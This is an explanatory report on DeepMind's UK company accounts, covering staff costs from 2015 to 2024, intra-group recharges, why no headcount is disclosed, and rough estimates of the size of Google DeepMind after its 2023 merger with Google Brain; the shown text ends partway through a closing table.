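# DeepMind's staff costs and headcount: what the UK accounts show, and how large Google DeepMind is

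## What do DeepMind's UK accounts say about its staff?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence lab that Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, for around £400 million according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*, and it now belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. The lab became known for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and now builds Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It has been called Google DeepMind since it merged with another Google research group in 2023.

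The lab has staff in several countries and is backed by more than one Alphabet company. Much of its direction now comes from the United States. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View and that Hassabis had moved from chief executive to a strategic chairman role. DeepMind Technologies Limited (the UK company), by contrast, is a single legal entity, number 07386350, with a registered office in London and no branches abroad. Like other British companies, it must send annual accounts to Companies House, the UK's company register, where anyone can read them.

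DeepMind's UK accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 don't give the lab's headcount, although people often cite them as a source for it. They do give staff costs, which came to £1,011.9 million in 2024.

News stories about the accounts have contributed to the mistaken belief that the filings report headcount. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, a Hong Kong newspaper's version of a CNBC story about the 2019 accounts, gives staff costs of £468 million and says DeepMind "now employs around 1,000 people worldwide". ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives a figure of "over 1,000 people" in an article about the 2020 accounts. Neither article attributes its headcount to the filing, but a hurried reader would assume that both numbers came from there. The assumption persisted in 2026, when the forecasting site FutureSearch considered how the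 UK company's "reported average UK headcount" would change between 2025 and 2027. Its answer began by noting that the company does not report this figure.

### Why there is no employee number

Section 411 of the Companies Act 2006 requires larger companies to state, in the notes to their accounts, the average number of people they employed during the year. When a company does so, an outsider can divide its total staff costs by that number to get a cost per head. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, did this for OpenAI's British arm, dividing total staff costs of £258 million by an average of 110 staff, both taken from its accounts.

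DeepMind's UK accounts give no headcount by which to divide staff costs, because other Alphabet companies employ its workforce. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 has a one-sentence section headed "Our people", which says the workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, and *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, contain the same sentence. The law requires a company to count its own employees. If other group companies employ everyone, the UK company has no employees to count, however many researchers work on its projects.

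That last step is a fairly safe inference. The directors don't explain why the number is missing, and they don't report a zero, which would have settled the matter. The accounts follow reduced disclosure rules, which are open to companies whose parent publishes group accounts, but none of the exemptions the directors say they used concerns employee numbers.

One exemption on the list lets the UK company leave out details of its dealings with other wholly owned Alphabet companies. The accounts therefore do not name the companies that employ the staff, which makes the number harder to find elsewhere. FutureSearch suggests Google UK Limited as a possible stand-in, but warns that a change in which staff such a company reports could shift the count by a tenth or more without any real hiring or firing.

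The rest of the document is consistent with a company that relies on staff employed by other group companies. In 2023 and 2024, the directors list among the main risks to the business the chance that those companies, which supply its talent, might fail to attract and keep it. Other group companies also bore the cost of the directors' pay in 2021 and 2022. Only the pages on carbon emissions treat staff as the company's own, referring to business travel by "the Company's employees and candidates". They put emissions from business travel and commuting at a combined 7,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2024.

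DeepMind's accounts for 2015 followed the reduced rules for small entities, which require less detail. Business Insider noted that the 2017 accounts gave no employee number, and FutureSearch found none in the accounts from 2019 onwards. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* also lists full accounts for 2016 and 2018, which are the obvious place to look next for a headcount.

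### What the staff cost line contains

The staff costs come from a note on operating profit, which lists a few of the company's expenses. In the 2024 accounts, the note has four lines.

| Line in the note | 2024 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs and other related costs | £1,011,924,000 | Pay, share awards and other costs of staff |
| Depreciation of tangible assets | £107,000 | The year's wear on furniture and fixtures |
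| Net foreign exchange gain | £555,000 | A gain from currency movements, which reduces expenses |
| Auditor's remuneration | £47,000 | The fee for checking the accounts |

Every item below the top line is very small. The company owns few physical assets. At the end of 2024 its furniture and fixtures had a book value of £176,000, and it had long since written its computers down to zero. The machines its researchers use belong to someone else.

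In the sentence most relevant to headcount, just under the four lines, the directors write in the 2024 accounts that staff and other costs include "recharges received of £1,011.9 million" from group companies. A recharge is a cost that one company in a group pays first and then bills to another. The sum equals the staff cost line, so that whole line consists of bills from elsewhere in Alphabet. The wording in the 2022 and 2023 accounts is less clear. It says the company arrives at its staff costs "after recharging" a sum "from group companies", which could be misread as the UK company sending the bills.

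Another Alphabet company employs DeepMind's researchers and pays their salaries. The UK company then receives a bill for the cost and records it under staff costs, although it employs none of the researchers.

This arrangement also means that the figure depends on how Alphabet divides its costs between its own companies. In all three years, the auditor, Ernst & Young, identified the recharging of "payroll and administrative related costs" as a risk because managers could override the normal controls there. It reviewed the company's transfer pricing policy (the rules for what group companies charge each other), tested the workings behind the recharges, and gave the accounts a clean opinion each time. This is decent evidence that the figure follows the group's own rules, but not that it matches the pay of any particular set of people, such as everyone who works for the lab in London.

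The staff costs include salaries and share-based pay, meaning pay in the form of shares in the parent company. The directors attributed the fall in expenses in 2022 to lower "staff costs including stock based compensation and other related charges". Share-based pay seriously complicates the figures, because the accounting cost of share awards can change a lot from one year to the next while the number of staff stays the same. The accounts do not separate salaries from shares, and they give no figures for pensions or employer's taxes. They also do not define "other related costs", which might cover travel, recruitment, laptops, office space or a share of Alphabet's general overheads. The auditor's phrase about administrative costs suggests that at least some overhead is included.

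The 2023 accounts give another reason to treat the label "staff costs" with caution. The directors attribute a £381 million rise in total expenses to "an increase in staff costs", but the staff cost line in the note rose by £232 million, which leaves about £150 million unexplained. Either the directors were simplifying or they were using a broader definition of staff costs than the note does, and the accounts do not show which.

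### What turnover means for a company with no outside customers

The UK company's turnover, its income from ordinary business, was £1,325.4 million in 2024. The directors define turnover as "research and development remuneration from other group undertakings", meaning what the rest of Alphabet pays the UK company for doing research. It does not include what customers pay for Gemini.

DeepMind's 2022 accounts give the most detail on how the group sets the UK company's fee, which is the expenses the company has incurred in doing the work plus a margin. The 2023 and 2024 accounts mention only that the fee includes a margin, but nothing in them points to a different method. Alphabet companies pay the researchers and bill the UK company, which adds a margin and bills Alphabet companies in turn. Payments of this kind cancel out in Alphabet's accounts for the whole group.

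In 2024, administration expenses, which include staff costs, came to £1,114.3 million. Turnover exceeded them by £211.1 million, or about 19% of the expenses. Other operating income of £6.1 million brought the operating profit to £217.2 million. The directors do not publish the rate of the margin, but the same calculation gives a surplus of about 10% for 2023 and 7% for 2022, so either the margin has changed or the fee is not based on exactly the expenses that the accounts show for each year.

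The group has not always paid this much. City AM reported that the UK company had expenses of £717 million in 2019 and turnover of only £265.5 million, which led to a heavy loss. In 2020 turnover more than tripled, to £826.2 million, and the company made its first profit. ITPro reported a suggestion of "creative accounting" and noted that DeepMind sold nothing directly to consumers and had announced no deals with outside firms. The change need not mean anything improper happened. A company that sells only to other companies in its group goes from loss to profit when they agree to pay more, so neither result is much of a guide to how the lab was doing.

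Turnover doesn't work as a rough gauge of staff either. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell by about £200 million, while staff costs rose by £186 million. The directors attribute the fall in expenses over the same period to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings", although the staff recharge had just passed £1 billion. Both can be true only if recharges for something other than staff dropped steeply, and expenses outside the staff cost line did fall from £564 million to £102 million. DeepMind's 2024 accounts do not identify which recharges fell. Computing is a plausible candidate, since City AM reported that the 2019 filing listed technical infrastructure among the causes of rising expenses. Another possibility is that Alphabet began to bill as staff costs some items that it had previously billed under another heading. Part of the 2024 rise in staff costs would then have come from relabelling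 rather than hiring or pay. The directors mention no such change, and they reprint the 2023 staff figure unchanged, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

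## How have DeepMind's staff costs changed since 2015?

The UK company's staff costs grew from £44.2 million in 2015 to £1,011.9 million in 2024, about 23 times as much. Costs roughly doubled each year until 2018, barely changed in 2020, doubled again in 2021 and fell by 39% in 2022 before rising again.

| Year | Staff costs (£ million) | Change on previous year (£ million) | Change on previous year (%) |
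|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44.2 | – | – |
| 2016 | about 105 | +61 | +138 |
| 2017 | about 200 | +95 | +90 |
| 2018 | 398 | +198 | +99 |
| 2019 | about 468 | +70 | +18 |
| 2020 | about 473 | +5 | +1 |
| 2021 | 969.4 | +496 | +105 |
| 2022 | 594.5 | −375 | −39 |
| 2023 | 826.2 | +232 | +39 |
| 2024 | 1,011.9 | +186 | +22 |

The figures from 2021 onwards come directly from the company's accounts, while those for 2018 to 2020 come from press reports of earlier filings. The 2016 and 2017 figures are round numbers, so growth rates calculated from them are approximate.

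All the figures are in pounds and are not adjusted for inflation. They are still safer to compare than the dollar figures in many news stories, because each story uses the exchange rate of its own time. The Standard converted DeepMind's 2019 loss at about $1.36 to the pound, while Newsio's *Alphabet’s AI lab, DeepMind, cut employee costs by nearly 40% in 2022* (2023) converted the 2022 staff costs at about $1.23. The same sum in pounds is almost 10% smaller in dollars at the lower rate.

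The latest accounts available are for 2024. *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a profile on the company data site CompTrack, lists 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the 2025 accounts, but searches have found no copy. The company may well have filed them on time. It has often finished its accounts close to the deadline. The directors signed the 2022 accounts on 28 September 2023 and the 2023 accounts on 24 September 2024.

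### Rapid growth to 2018, then a pause

DeepMind's staff costs were nine times as high in 2018 as in 2015. The largest percentage rise came in 2016, from a small base, but the 2018 rise of nearly £200 million was more than three times as large in pounds. Growth then slowed to 18% in 2019 and about 1% in 2020.

Press reports give different figures for DeepMind's staff costs in 2019. ITPro gives £473 million, while The Standard, repeating a CNBC story about the 2019 filing, gives £468 million. ITPro's figure is probably for 2020, since its article is about the 2020 accounts.

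Analytics India Magazine reports that staff costs "saw an increase of £473 million, from £467 million in 2019". An increase of that size would have taken staff costs to £940 million in 2020, which is more than the company's turnover that year (£826.2 million) and hard to reconcile with its profit of £43.8 million. The sentence makes sense if "of" is a slip for "to", in which case costs rose from £467 million to £473 million. The 2019 figure differs from The Standard's by £1 million, presumably because of rounding. The 2020 accounts should include the figures for both years, so they could be used to check this reading.

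The magazine inferred from the supposed increase that DeepMind was "actively hiring". A rise of about £5 million isn't evidence of that, nor is it evidence of a hiring freeze, since a drop in the cost of share awards could have offset the pay of new recruits.

### How the start year decides the growth rate

The growth rate of DeepMind's staff costs depends largely on the start year. Staff costs rose by 70% from 2022 to 2024, or about 30% a year, but by only 4% from 2021 to 2024, or less than 1.5% a year. British consumer prices rose by much more than 4% between 2021 and 2024, so staff costs fell over that period after adjusting for inflation.

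Average growth in staff costs is steadier over longer periods, but it still depends on the starting year. From 2015 the average is 42% a year, though much of that comes from early doublings of a very small sum. The average is about 17% a year from 2018, almost the same from 2019, and 21% from 2020.

17% is the most defensible of these rates for growth over the past several years. It hardly changes if the period starts in 2019 instead of 2018, and the period includes both the 2021 peak and the 2022 low. But it depends on the 2024 figure being comparable with the earlier ones, which is open to some doubt.

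The table shows staff costs falling by 39% and then rising by 39%, but in 2023 they were still 15% below their 2021 level because the rise started from a smaller sum.

### The 2021 peak and the 2022 fall

The closure of DeepMind's office in Edmonton, Canada, its first research office outside Britain, can't explain the fall in staff costs in 2022. DeepMind announced the closure in January 2023, after the 2022 financial year had ended, and staff costs rose the following year. Newsio mentioned the closure after describing the 2022 figures as a 39% cut in employee costs, which could easily lead readers to think that the lab had shed a large part of its staff.

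The directors' explanation in DeepMind's 2022 accounts mentions share awards and other charges. It is compatible with fewer staff, a lower cost for share awards, or a change in how Alphabet divided its bills between companies.

There is little evidence that the workforce shrank. The directors mention no redundancies, and if a loss of staff had caused most of the fall in costs, the lab would have had to hire on a similar scale in 2023 to bring them back up. The environmental figures in the accounts suggest, if anything, that the offices were busier. Energy use rose from 2.7 million to 9.7 million kilowatt-hours in 2022, and emissions from business travel and commuting rose from 100 to 2,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

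However, those figures deserve very little weight. The pandemic probably held down the 2021 numbers, the company had better commuting data in 2022, and the 2022 energy figure relied on estimates. The company lowered its energy figure the next year, to 6.7 million kilowatt-hours, mainly because it had switched to actual data. Energy use and commuting could have risen in 2022 even if some staff had left.

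A lower cost for share awards is better supported, because the directors name it, although they don't give an amount. Alphabet might have granted fewer shares or finished charging for a large batch of earlier awards. The cost could also have fallen with Alphabet's share price, which dropped sharply in 2022, if Alphabet bills the UK company for shares at their market price on the day staff receive them. The accounts don't describe the billing method, so this last possibility is a guess.

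Staff costs fell by £375 million in 2022, but total administration expenses fell by only £244 million, from £1,254 million to £1,010 million, so other expenses must have risen by about £130 million. Alphabet may have begun to bill under other headings some items that it had previously billed as staff costs, but this could explain at most that £130 million, or about a third of the fall in staff costs. The other £244 million left the UK company's books altogether, either because Alphabet no longer incurred those costs or because another company in the group had taken them on.

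2021 was probably an unusual year. Staff costs more than doubled that year after hardly rising in 2020. Between 2020 and 2022, they rose from about £473 million to £594.5 million, an average of roughly 12% a year. At that rate, the 2021 figure would have been about £530 million, but it was almost £440 million higher. A large temporary charge in 2021 would explain both that year's jump and the fall in 2022, whereas a staff cut in 2022 would explain only the fall.

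The balance sheet contains a hint of such a charge. The UK company owed other group companies £440.6 million at the end of 2021, £53.0 million at the end of 2022, and about £120 million at the end of each of the next two years. An unusually large bill late in 2021 would produce that pattern.

Slow payment of ordinary bills would have the same effect, and there are signs of that too. Other group companies owed the UK company £623.4 million at the end of 2021 and £234.3 million a year later, so large sums were owed both to and by the UK company. The balances also include cash pooled between group companies, and the accounts don't identify what any of the bills were for.

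The most likely main cause of the fall is therefore an exceptional cost in 2021, probably connected with share awards, and the least likely is a large loss of staff. The directors' report for 2021 would be the best place to check this, since the directors would normally have commented there on the year's rise in expenses.

### Recovery in 2023 and 2024

Staff costs rose by £232 million in 2023, the year DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google research group. In the 2023 accounts, DeepMind's directors write that bringing the teams together "had no impact on the operations of the company", which suggests that the rise didn't come from a large group of Google Brain staff moving into the UK company's accounts. The statement is about operations rather than costs, so it doesn't quite rule out new staff costs for former Google Brain employees.

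In 2024 staff costs passed £1 billion for the first time, exceeding the 2021 peak by £43 million. Total administration expenses still fell by £277 million because the company's other expenses dropped steeply. The next table shows total expenses minus staff costs for each year.

| Year | Administration expenses (£ million) | Staff costs (£ million) | Other expenses (£ million) | Staff costs as a share of the total |
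|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,254 | 969 | 285 | 77% |
| 2022 | 1,010 | 595 | 415 | 59% |
| 2023 | 1,391 | 826 | 564 | 59% |
| 2024 | 1,114 | 1,012 | 102 | 91% |

Total expenses are a poor guide to DeepMind's staffing because other expenses vary so much. Other expenses almost doubled between 2021 and 2023, then fell by 82% in 2024. As a result, total expenses fell by a fifth in 2024, although staff costs rose by 22%. Between 2021 and 2024, total expenses fell by 11% while staff costs rose slightly.

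Staff costs were no more stable as a share of expenses in earlier years. The Standard reported that the "vast majority" of spending in 2019 went on staff and related costs. At £468 million, these costs were about 65% of the £717 million total that City AM gave for that year.

The directors attribute the 2024 drop to lower recharges, but some of the company's smaller costs also fell. DeepMind's 2024 accounts show that its academic donations and sponsorships fell from £14.4 million to £3.9 million. Its year-end trade creditors and accruals, which are mostly unpaid bills from outside suppliers and costs not yet billed, fell from £41 million to £13 million. Both changes suggest that the UK company was buying and funding less on its own account. They are small compared with the £462 million drop, so lower recharges probably do explain most of it.

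The drop could be due to a change in the terms between Alphabet companies. The 2023 accounts describe the UK company's income as "Research and Development Service Revenue", and the 2024 accounts call it "Contract research and development service revenue". The surplus of turnover over expenses also grew in 2024. A new agreement under which the UK company no longer bore certain costs, such as computing, would explain the lower recharges and perhaps the new label and the larger surplus. The directors report no such agreement, and they may only have tidied up the wording.

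If DeepMind reclassified some other expenses as staff costs in 2024, the change could, at the extreme, account for the entire £186 million increase in staff costs, because other expenses fell by more than twice that amount. In that case, staff costs under the old classification would have been flat in 2024, and their average growth since 2018 would have been about 13% a year instead of 17%.

There is no direct evidence for a shift on anything like that scale, and there is one modest sign that activity grew. Emissions from business travel and commuting rose by about 35% in 2024, compared with a 2023 figure that the company had recalculated by the same method. The directors attribute the rise mainly to more business travel. The same staff could have travelled more often, but the increase fits better with a growing operation than with a change in labelling alone.

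## Can staff costs be turned into a headcount?

Staff costs give only a very rough idea of how many people work for DeepMind. Dividing the UK company's 2024 staff costs by the cost per head at other companies gives a range of about 430 to 2,900 people. DeepMind's own cost per head would give a better estimate, but calculating it requires a headcount, and the headcounts DeepMind gave before its 2023 merger with Google Brain were round numbers from an interview, a job listing and press statements.

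### Headcounts before the merger

In December 2017 Hassabis told Prince Harry, who was guest-editing a BBC radio programme, that DeepMind had grown from around 100 people when Google bought it to over 700. *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*, Business Insider's report on the interview, also quoted a DeepMind job listing from December 2016 that put staff at over 350, up from 70 two and a half years earlier. The early figures are slightly inconsistent. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, but the listing implies a staff of 70 around the middle of that year, fewer than the 100 or so Hassabis gave for the time of the sale.

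In 2019, eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* found that LinkedIn listed 838 DeepMind employees. In December 2020, The Standard gave a figure of around 1,000 people worldwide, which it took from a CNBC story. In October 2021, CNBC's *Alphabet’s DeepMind A.I. lab turns a profit for the first time ever* made clear that DeepMind itself had supplied that number and now put its staff at over 1,000. DeepMind did not specify how many people it had added in 2020.

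| Date | Headcount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, at Google's purchase | around 100 | Hassabis, looking back in 2017 |
| December 2016 | over 350 | DeepMind job listing |
| December 2017 | over 700 | Hassabis, on the radio |
| 2019 | 838 | LinkedIn |
| December 2020 | around 1,000 | DeepMind, to the press |
| October 2021 | over 1,000 | DeepMind, to the press |

Searches have found no later figure from before the merger in April 2023. That leaves a gap of about eighteen months, which includes all of 2022, when staff costs fell by 39%.

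None of these numbers comes from the accounts, although journalists often printed them alongside figures that do. The closest pairing is in Synced's *Alphabet Pledges to Keep Funding AI Subsidiary DeepMind* (2020), which cited the documents filed in December 2020 and then gave the £468 million of staff costs and DeepMind's "1,000 employees around the world" in the same sentence.

eFinancialCareers was more careful, and told its readers that DeepMind "doesn't say how many people it employs" before it turned to LinkedIn. It arrived at about £478,000 a head, using the 2018 accounts. The caveat didn't travel with the estimate. City AM repeated the £478,000 in its article on the 2019 accounts, without mentioning LinkedIn or the fact that the sum used the previous year's costs.

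### Dividing the 2019 staff costs

Dividing DeepMind's 2019 staff costs of about £468 million by 1,000 people gives £468,000 each. This is close to the eFinancialCareers estimate for 2018, but the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both calculations divide a UK company's costs by an approximate worldwide headcount from after the end of the financial year.

The date of the headcount makes a noticeable difference. DeepMind gave the figure of around 1,000 almost a year after the period covered by the 2019 accounts ended. LinkedIn's figure of 838 is from 2019, and dividing by it gives about £558,000 a head, 19% more than dividing by 1,000. But LinkedIn's count is imprecise, because some employees have no profile and some people leave an old job on theirs. DeepMind's figure is also rounded. "Around 1,000" could easily mean 900 or 1,100, which would give £520,000 or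 £425,000 a head.

Differences in location are harder to adjust for. The headcount covers DeepMind's staff in every country, while the accounts cover one British company, which had no branches abroad in 2024, according to DeepMind. If the staff cost line covers only people in Britain, dividing it by 1,000 understates the cost per head. With 800 of the 1,000 in Britain, for example, the figure would be £585,000. But the costs may include work done abroad even without foreign branches, because an Alphabet company in France or Canada could employ researchers there and bill the UK company for their work. The accounts don't give the location of the staff behind these recharges.

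The £468,000 figure is also not a typical salary, because staff costs include share awards and other costs besides pay. eFinancialCareers noted that its own figure included pensions and travel. Even the pay portion is an average, which a few very highly paid people can raise. CNBC reported that DeepMind's leading researchers could command more than $1 million a year, so the median employee probably earned much less than the average.

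Dividing later years' staff costs by the 2019 figure of £468,000 a head gives about 1,010 people in 2020, 2,070 in 2021 and 1,270 in 2022. DeepMind would have had to double its staff in 2021 and then lose 800 people in 2022, and there is no other sign of that. In October 2021 it still described itself as having over 1,000 employees, which a company with 2,000 would be unlikely to say. Cost per head must therefore have risen sharply in 2021. With 1,100 staff, it would have been about £880,000, almost twice the 2019 figure.

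So there is no stable cost per head to apply to later years. Using the 2019 figure would give about 2,200 people for 2024. If each person cost 25% more in 2024 than in 2019, which is plausible after several years of high inflation and fierce competition for AI researchers, the estimate would drop to about 1,700.

### Working backwards from other companies

Another approach is to divide DeepMind's staff costs by the cost per employee at companies that publish their employee numbers. The British subsidiaries of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish theirs.

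City AM's *Anthropic* reported that Anthropic's British arm had staff costs of £24 million and a headcount of 43 in 2024, or about £558,000 each. OpenAI's British arm had staff costs of £258 million and an average of 110 people in 2025, according to its accounts, or about £2.3 million each. OpenAI's 2024 figures are a fairer comparison with DeepMind's 2024 costs. Its British staff cost £60.7 million that year, according to Ingham, and City AM gave its headcount as 55, or about £1.1 million each.

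City AM's *Google UK cuts 400 jobs as turnover nears £3bn* gives a 2024 headcount of 7,029 for Google UK Limited, Google's main British subsidiary, but no staff costs. It also gives turnover of £2.89 billion and a pre-tax profit of £403.3 million, which leaves total expenses of roughly £2.49 billion. Even if Google UK had spent all of that on staff, the average cost per person would have been only about £354,000.

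| Company and year | Staff costs | Headcount | Cost per head | Implied DeepMind staff, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google UK, 2024 | up to £2.49 billion | 7,029 | up to £354,000 | 2,900 or more |
| Anthropic UK, 2024 | £24 million | 43 | £558,000 | 1,800 |
| OpenAI UK, 2024 | £60.7 million | 55 | £1.1 million | 920 |
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | £258 million | 110 | £2.3 million | 430 |

The last column is DeepMind's £1,011.9 million divided by each cost per head.

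The estimate of 430 is the easiest to reject. It divides DeepMind's 2024 staff costs by OpenAI's 2025 cost per head, which had more than doubled since 2024. It is also lower than the 700 people Hassabis counted seven years earlier, though some of them may have worked outside Britain.

The Google UK estimate is probably too high. Google UK's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* describes a company that provides marketing as well as research and development to the rest of the group. Many of its staff presumably cost less than AI researchers. If the average person at DeepMind costs more than the average at Google UK, the same £1,011.9 million pays for fewer people.

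That leaves a range of roughly 900 to 1,800, and neither end is very certain. Anthropic's British arm is a comparable research lab subsidiary, but it is so small that a few senior hires could shift its average cost per head. It also grew from six people to 43. Companies must by law report their average headcount over the year, so 43 is probably the average. If it is the year-end figure instead, and growth was steady, the average would be about 25 and the cost per head close to £1 million. DeepMind's implied headcount would then fall from 1,800 to about 1,000. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's figure of 55.

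DeepMind's staff cost line may also include costs that the other companies record elsewhere, such as office overheads. If it does, all four estimates are too high.

### Why share awards spread the answers so widely

Most of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from share-based pay. Salaries differ as well, but by less.

| Cost per head | Anthropic UK, 2024 | OpenAI UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
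| Wages and salaries | £286,000 | £794,000 |
| Share awards | £223,000 | £1,527,000 |
| All staff costs | £558,000 | £2,345,000 |

OpenAI's wages per head were nearly three times Anthropic's, and its share awards per head were almost seven times as large. Share awards account for £1.3 million of the £1.8 million gap in total cost.

The reason is how companies account for share awards. A company normally estimates an award's value when it grants it, then spreads that value as a cost over the years the employee must stay to earn it. The yearly cost therefore depends on the company's valuation at the time of the award. Two researchers with the same job, salary and number of shares can have very different recorded costs if one joined before a steep rise in the valuation and the other joined afterwards. A company that has just hired a lot of people on large awards will report high staff costs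 per head for several years.

Share awards are less steady than wages, as Anthropic's figures show. In 2023 its British arm spent £1.6 million on wages and £1.7 million on share awards for six people. By 2024 wages per head had risen about 7%, while share awards per head had fallen about 21%. Neither percentage means much on its own with so few people, but the contrast is what one would expect.

DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, a listed company, rather than in a start-up whose value might multiply within a year. That is some reason to expect DeepMind's cost per head to be nearer Anthropic's in 2024 than OpenAI's in 2025, but not a strong one, because Alphabet can make very large awards to staff it fears losing. If DeepMind's accounts separated salaries from shares, as the other two companies' do, an outsider could compare salaries alone and get a narrower range.

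### Does Google UK employ DeepMind's staff?

If Google UK employs DeepMind's British staff, its headcount sets an upper limit on their number, but neither company's published statements show whether it does. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, which Alphabet publishes on its investor website, mentions only "other Alphabet group companies". The plural suggests more than one employer, although it could be standard wording. Google UK's equivalent statement for 2024 mentions research and development but not DeepMind.

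If Google UK does employ all of them, DeepMind had at most 7,029 staff in Britain in 2024. UKTN's *Hundreds of jobs cut at Google UK, accounts reveal* (2025) confirms that this figure is an average for the year, so it covers the same period as the staff costs. The limit is too high to be much help, because it is more than twice the highest estimate above and includes everyone in Google UK's marketing business.

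Google UK's expenses could have included all £1,011.9 million of DeepMind's staff costs, although that would be a large share of the total, about 41%. If Google UK employed 1,800 DeepMind staff on that basis, its other 5,200 or so employees would have cost no more than about £282,000 each, which is plausible. The equivalent figures for 1,000 or 2,500 DeepMind staff are also plausible, so this calculation can't identify the right number.

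Google UK is a flawed yardstick if its average already includes DeepMind's people. They would have pulled that average up, and the estimate of 2,900 would be based partly on comparing DeepMind with itself.

Changes in Google UK's headcount don't reveal DeepMind's either. Google UK's headcount fell by 393 in 2024, from 7,422, while DeepMind's staff costs rose by £186 million. DeepMind's staff may be on another company's payroll, or Google UK may have cut sales and marketing jobs faster than it hired researchers. Searches found no Google UK figures for 2025.

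### FutureSearch's forecast

FutureSearch faced the same lack of disclosure when it forecast DeepMind's British headcount. Its central estimate was that headcount would grow by about 9% from 2025 to 2027, or a little over 4% a year. It gave a 10% chance that headcount would fall by more than 11% over that period and a 10% chance that it would grow by more than 37%. If the 2025 headcount were 1,500, that would mean a range of about 1,340 to 2,060 people in 2027.

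FutureSearch counted DeepMind's London job adverts and Alphabet's rising spending on AI as reasons to expect growth. It counted the shift of leadership to California and competition from Anthropic and OpenAI for London researchers as reasons against. It put the chance of a smaller workforce at 25% to 30%. But it attributed the width of its range mainly to uncertainty about which company's headcount would be used in place of DeepMind's.

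Because the forecast is a percentage, it doesn't need a starting headcount, but checking it would still require headcounts for both years. FutureSearch mentioned an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 British employees. Dividing the 2024 staff costs by that range gives about £500,000 to £1 million per employee, which includes Anthropic's 2024 figure and stops just short of OpenAI's for that year. The fit is encouraging, but FutureSearch doesn't explain how its sources arrived at the estimate, and they may have started from the old figure of 1,000 that DeepMind gave to the press.

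## How large is Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger?

Google DeepMind had roughly 5,600 to 6,000 staff in 2025, according to the best press figures. Searches found no headcount for the combined lab from Google, and no well-sourced total for 2026. Based on the press figures, the lab appears to have more than doubled in the two years after the merger, though part of the growth came from existing teams that Google moved into it.

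### How Google combined the two groups

On 20 April 2023, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with the Brain team, part of Google Research, under Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the rest of Google Research would continue under James Manyika, working on subjects including algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health. The new lab therefore didn't include all of Google's AI researchers.

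Neither the announcement nor *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis's (2023) note to staff, gave a headcount for either side. Searches have found no published count of Google Brain's staff, but it can be roughly estimated by subtraction. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, put the number of people under Hassabis at around 5,600, up from 2,500 two years earlier, around the time of the merger.

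If the 2,500 covers the combined lab, Brain's size is that figure minus the number of people who came from DeepMind. DeepMind said in 2021 that it had over 1,000 people. Revelio Labs analyses online profiles and other public workforce data, and its estimate in *How many employees work at DeepMind?* implies about 1,800 for early 2023. That would leave between about 700 and 1,500 people for Brain.

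The 2,500 might instead cover DeepMind alone, but that seems less likely because The Information attributes Hassabis's wider remit to teams he took on after the merger and doesn't count Brain among them. The estimate for Brain is still little better than a guess.

### Why the merger need not show in the UK accounts

The UK company's 2023 accounts describe the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no impact on the company's operations, and its 2024 accounts repeat this. This is plausible because Google put two teams under one manager, which doesn't require one company to buy another. Staff can get a new manager while keeping the same employer, contract and payroll.

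Geography makes this even more plausible. Brain was based in Mountain View and DeepMind in London, and The Straits Times reported that their researchers continued to work on separate continents after the merger. A Brain researcher in California presumably stayed on the payroll of an American Google company, which would have had no obvious reason to bill the UK company for the researcher's pay.

The balance sheet fits this account. The UK company's goodwill, an asset that can arise when one business takes over another, stayed at £1.2 million in 2023, and the company added only £7,000 of physical assets. This is weak evidence, since a transfer of staff within a group might not change either figure.

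The £232 million rise in UK staff costs in 2023 could have come from Brain's arrival, but new recruits, higher pay or larger share awards would explain it equally well. Staff costs had also been higher in 2021, two years before Brain joined, so the UK company could reach that level without it. At the 2019 cost of about £468,000 a head, 700 people from Brain would have cost roughly £230 million between the merger and the end of the year, which is close to the actual rise. But the headcount and the cost per head are both very uncertain, and 1,500 people would have cost about £490 million.

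Alphabet's group accounts don't show how large Google DeepMind is, partly because the company changed how it reported DeepMind just before the merger. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet had moved DeepMind out of "Other Bets", its category for investments with less immediate impact, and into corporate costs from the start of that year. The cost of Other Bets could therefore fall in 2023 without DeepMind shrinking, and a rise in corporate costs doesn't show how many people joined DeepMind.

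### Published headcounts of the combined lab

The most widely seen figure, about 6,000 employees in 2025, comes from a Wall Street Journal article of 7 August 2025 about Microsoft's recruitment of DeepMind staff. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* cites the article for this number. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft AI Chief Raids Google's Talent Pool* repeats it in a summary of the Journal's reporting, without explaining how the newspaper got it.

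The recruitment software company MokaHR gives a higher figure of around 8,000 employees by early 2026, up from roughly 1,567 in 2022, but it names no source for either number. The 2022 figure is close to the 1,600 to 1,700 that Revelio Labs' data imply for that year, so it may be a count of DeepMind profiles from before the merger. If so, it excludes Brain, and most of the apparent fivefold growth could come from comparing DeepMind alone with a much larger merged organisation.

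| Date | Headcount | Source | Type of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2,500 | The Information, looking back in 2025 | Press figure | Staff under Hassabis, probably including Brain |
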